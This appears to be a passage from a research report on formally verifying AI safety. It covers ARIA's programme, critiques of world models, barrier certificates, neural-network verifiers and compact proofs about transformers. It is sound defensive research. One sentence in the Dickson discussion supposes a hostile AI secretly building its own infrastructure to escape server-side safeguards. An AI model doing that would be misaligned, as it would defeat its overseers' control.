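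The programme has produced some work on physical systems. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding in the original applications area. One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA also funded 22 theory projects and wants them to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. It needs a common language because models may have to connect with each other. For instance, a model of an epidemic may have to connect with one of the electricity grid, because a lockdown changes demand for electricity.

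In December 2026, ARIA still described its main demonstrations as future work, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The revised plan keeps power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as later goals. ARIA does not attribute the changes to any failure of physical modelling, so they are not evidence that the original idea was unworkable, but they leave less time and money to test it.

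### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon obtain strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. His main example is NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

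Defenders reply that Dickson demands too much. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, points out that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Steve Omohundro, who helped start this line of work, adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he also argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. Another participant answered that this knowledge is hard to use, since nobody could work out from quantum theory alone how water freezes under pressure, and that engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins instead.

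The 2026 proofs support Omohundro's point about design, since they rely on processors built to follow a manual. They do not refute Dickson's main objection, because the proofs for 123 libraries and for Signal assume that the hardware works, just as the rover's did.

Dickson's second example is synthetic DNA. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the body's starting state would be just as hard. Google researchers collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain.

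Ammann thinks a much cruder model, which does not simulate the body, would be enough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, and it works only if the model never misses a real interaction between proteins. It also covers only one route to harm, since, as Dickson notes, someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells.

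Omohundro would avoid the biological prediction. A safety board would list permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. This is much closer to what AI can already verify, because the theorem concerns a list and a machine. The board would still have to judge each sequence, and researchers could not make a new one, even a harmless one, until the board had judged it.

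Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought it would greatly help with models only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann disagreed, citing WorldCoder as early evidence. She was right about software, since Specula can model real distributed systems and AI models helped Zellic build its model of x86 programs. The question is still open for physical systems, because the AI-written simulators have mostly been tried in games and simulations, without bounds on their errors.

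Dickson also asks how a user would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. The 2026 software proofs partly address this, because each is about a particular file, and anyone with a copy can check that it matches the file in the proof. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no copy to check. Ammann suggests hardware that can prove what it is running, but the hardware would have to resist tampering.

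Hatfield-Dodds argues more broadly in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that requiring a world model just moves the problem, since developers must then show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann accepts that the world-model approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids but not chatbots, whose effects depend on what individual people do. This is a substantial concession, because language models and agents that deal with people are among the systems that most need safeguards.

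Even a purely digital requirement can be too broad. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's article imagined a program that sends only ordinary requests but triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Proving that this could never happen would require a world model that includes every server the program might reach, with all its bugs. Omohundro proposed protecting the servers instead. If a proof shows that a server handles every possible request safely, its owner does not need a model of the AI system sending the requests. Claude's crash-freedom proofs are an early step in this direction. Another participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in secret. Omohundro agreed that this was a serious problem and said he did not yet understand how to manage the transition.

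## Safety certificates for neural networks and physical controllers

Even with an accurate enough world model, guaranteed safe AI needs a proof that the AI system stays safe within that model. Control engineers have a standard way to prove this for simple machines, and language models now write some of the proofs. Nobody can yet prove this for a large neural network, but developers can sometimes check the network's outputs instead.

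### Barrier functions

A barrier function assigns a number to every state of a system. The number must be negative in every possible starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and it must never rise as the system runs.

For example, let the state be a single number x that halves at each step. It starts within 1 of zero and must stay within 2. A suitable barrier function is

$$B(x)=x^2-2$$

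Three checks are enough to prove safety:

1. At the start, x² is at most 1, so B is at most −1.
2. In the unsafe region, x² is more than 4, so B is more than 2.
3. Each step changes B from x² − 2 to x²/4 − 2, which is never larger.

B starts negative and never rises, so it never becomes positive, and the state never reaches the unsafe region. The proof covers every starting point and every future step without tracing any individual path.

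A bad choice of B fails one of the checks, so an untrusted AI system can safely supply the function. For instance, x² − 5 fails because it is negative at the unsafe point x = 2.1.

When a neural network controls the system, the safety proof also needs a bound on the network's error. Suppose the next state is x + u, where the network chooses u. It was trained to output −x/2, and its output is always within 0.1 of that. B can now rise slightly, for example when x moves from 0 to 0.1, but safety requires only that B never goes from negative to positive. When B is negative, x is within about 1.41 of zero, so the next state is within about 0.81 of zero and B stays negative. The hard part is proving the 0.1 bound for every x where B is negative, including values that nobody has tested.

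*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a loop that engineers often use to find barriers. A learner trains a small neural network on sample states to serve as the barrier. A solver then searches for states that violate the conditions, and the learner trains again on any the solver finds. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training. Its loss function covers whole regions of states, so when the loss reaches zero, the barrier is valid and needs no separate check.

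Related certificates can bound the probability of failure in systems with random disturbances. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), an algorithm trained controllers and certificates together for four systems, including a pendulum that its controller had to swing upright with a weak motor. Each certificate guarantees at least a 95% chance of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

Most of these systems have few dimensions, meaning that a few numbers describe their state. The largest in *Training with Hard Constraints* have five. Checking a system cell by cell soon becomes impractical as dimensions are added, since dividing each of six dimensions into 100 intervals produces a trillion cells.

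### Certificates written by language models

A language model can propose a barrier as a formula. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) fine-tunes a model to do this. *BarrierBench* (2025) provides 100 systems for testing the approach, 68 of which also need a controller. A language model suggests the form of the barrier, and an SMT solver checks the result.

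Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, added Lean for conditions that the solvers cannot settle. In one of their examples, the state is a point in the plane that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The language model wrote a controller that pushes the point back towards the origin, and a barrier that is equivalent to

$$B(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2-1$$

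B is negative inside a circle of radius 1. The unsafe disc lies outside that circle, since its nearest point is about 1.83 from the origin. SMT solvers quickly confirmed that B has the required signs and that the controller stays within its limits. The remaining condition, that the point always moves inwards when it is on the circle, involves a cosine, and the only suitable solver stopped after 30 seconds without an answer. An AI agent then tried to prove this condition in Lean. Its first two attempts contained errors, but Lean accepted the third, which shows that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

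LLM2Cert found and verified certificates for 81 of 105 systems, compared with 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. When Cao and colleagues tested both methods on the finished certificates, Lean did much better on systems with functions such as cosines, while SMT solvers were faster and more successful on polynomials.

Of the 105 systems, 25 have at least five dimensions, which is larger than usual. LLM2Cert verified eight of the 14 high-dimensional systems that Cao and colleagues built for the benchmark. Of 51 systems that older tools could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40 and the older tools together verified 19. Only 11 of the older tools' 19 certificates passed when Cao and colleagues removed simplifications, such as ignoring a small region around the target.

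The SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions behind the 81 certificates, so most of the results depend on a solver as well as on Lean's kernel. The controllers are also short formulas. A neural network controller is harder to verify because its output has to be bounded.

### Propagating bounds through a network

A network verifier starts with a range of possible inputs and calculates the range of possible values at each layer. Take a tiny network with one input x, two neurons and one output y:

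$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The aim is to prove that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. For these inputs, both neurons have values between 0 and 1, so the verifier concludes that y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the ranges do not show that h₁ and h₂ can never both be 1.

The verifier can prove the property by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is between −1 and 0, h₁ is always 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 1, h₂ is always 0, and y is again at most 1.

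Ranges that are too wide can prevent a verifier from proving a true property, but they cannot make it prove a false one. The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each neuron the verifier has to split, so thirty such neurons could require about a billion cases. The best tools split fewer neurons by tracking how each one depends on the input, and they run many cases at once on graphics chips.

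### VNN-COMP 2026

Developers of these tools compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). These are some of the tasks:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
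|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions for controllers, with two to six state dimensions | 1,000–4,000 | The barrier conditions hold for every state |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same label |
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
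| Predicted settings for power grids | 4,000–680,000 | Any violations of the grid's limits stay small |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels do not change the label |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. These totals do not show how many of the 18 problems about VGG-16 it solved. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, so AI can also help build verifiers.

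Many of the properties cover only inputs close to one example. A proof that small changes to a photograph cannot alter the label the network gives it does not show that the label is right, or that the network handles other photographs well. Networks that are easier to verify can also be less accurate. One classifier in the competition, trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% keep their correct label. For a version trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

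A proof about a sentence classifier can leave a lot out. One such classifier recognises medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The developers collected many rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, or any rewording whose list falls outside the box.

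The verifiers can be wrong. The competition's organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one established tool and a single such answer from the winner. Most tools do not produce a proof that a small independent program could check, though the organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) starts to bring these checks into Lean. On 30 problems about small networks that recognise handwritten digits, its Lean program proved six properties, while an unverified external program reported that 13 were true. The six proofs rely on more than Lean's kernel, because the program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot check.

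### Compact proofs about small transformers

Language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention to give more weight to the most relevant parts of their input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a transformer works makes it easier to prove claims about its performance.

The team trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. The team aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

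One way is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of calculation, which would grow 64-fold with each extra number in the list.

The researchers then found that the trained models work in two steps. First, a model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominates. It then copies whatever it is attending to, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

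The transformer's structure allows a shortcut. For the input 5, 9, 20, 7, a written proof shows that the model must answer correctly if it does so on certain simpler lists, which end in 7 and contain 20 and at most one of the other numbers. Checking only such lists, and assuming the worst about their order, reduces the calculation by a factor of about four million.

| Proof method | Calculations per model | Average accuracy proved |
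|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic shortcut | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The bound falls because a shorter proof must use worst-case assumptions for every part of the model it does not cover in detail. For proofs of the same length, explanations that matched a model's workings more closely tended to give tighter bounds.

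Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices (grids of parameters) with simpler ones, each of which introduced a small error. In practice the errors mostly did not build up, but the researchers had no short proof of this, so they had to assume the worst combination. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound useless. This problem is likely to matter more in larger models, because a model with dozens of layers has far more places for such errors to accumulate.

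Later work applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proves accuracy bounds for networks that learned to combine permutations, and argues that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a fixed number, and gives a formal proof about a kind of layer that the transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, because a good explanation should lead to a short proof and a tight bound. None of these projects comes close to certifying a useful language model.

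### The distance to a frontier model

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 Lean prover, has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 80 million times as many as the transformers that find the largest number. The companies that make the most capable models generally do not publish the models' sizes.

Researchers have proved properties of parts of older or smaller language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds how attention behaves in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, when particular inputs change slightly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simplified networks that researchers use as stand-ins for a model's layers to interpret it. It proves limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer when words are swapped for synonyms, mostly for GPT-2 but also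 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

Ladner and Althoff worked on one layer at a time because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model. They propose to join the proofs by showing that every possible output of one part falls within the input range covered by the next proof. At one layer of GPT-2, the range they could cover was still about five times too small.

Neural networks also lack some of the properties one would want to prove about them. In tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. A better verifier would not help in such cases, because the model itself would have to change.

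The number of possible prompts is another obstacle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. To avoid this, the verifier needs either a set of prompts with a simple formal description or information about how the model works.

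A search of the research literature up to December 2026 found no machine-checked proof that covers the behaviour of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, a reliable upper bound on the probability of an unsafe output. Such a bound would not require reasoning about every prompt, but a bound for typical prompts would give little assurance against an attacker who searches for unusual ones.

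### Certifying each output

Developers can instead leave the network unverified and check what it produces. LLM2Cert does this by checking the controllers a language model writes, without proving anything about the model itself. When the model failed on 24 systems, those systems were left without a certificate, but no unsafe controller passed the checks. The verified programs that AI systems write in Dafny, Verus and Lean rely on the same idea.

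It can also work for actions or the steps of a plan. In the earlier system, where the next state is x + u, a frontier model could choose u. Before each step, a small program would calculate B(x + u) and allow the action if the result is zero or less. Otherwise, it would use u = −x/2, which halves the state.

If the model outputs u = 0.3 at x = 1, then B(1.3) = −0.31 and the program allows the action. If the model outputs 0.6, then B(1.6) = 0.56, so the program moves the state to 0.5 instead. As long as every action goes through this program, the state can never move more than about 1.41 from zero, whatever the model outputs. The proof concerns only the barrier, the small program and the fallback, so it would be no harder for a model with a trillion parameters. However, the program rejects some moves that stay within the safety limit of 2, such as the move to 1.6.

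This method needs a formula that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, so it leaves out most advice, teaching, negotiation and persuasion.

Outputs that are safe one at a time can also do harm together. An AI system that buys chemicals might place ten harmless orders whose contents combine into a poison. To catch this, the checker would have to keep a record of earlier orders, and the world model would have to cover the chemistry.

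Cao and colleagues allowed up to 40 minutes per system, which is reasonable for designing a controller but far too slow for steering a car. For fast decisions, engineers have to prove the barrier and the fallback in advance, leaving only a quick calculation at each step. This requires a safe fallback to exist. A car can usually brake, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no action that is always safe.
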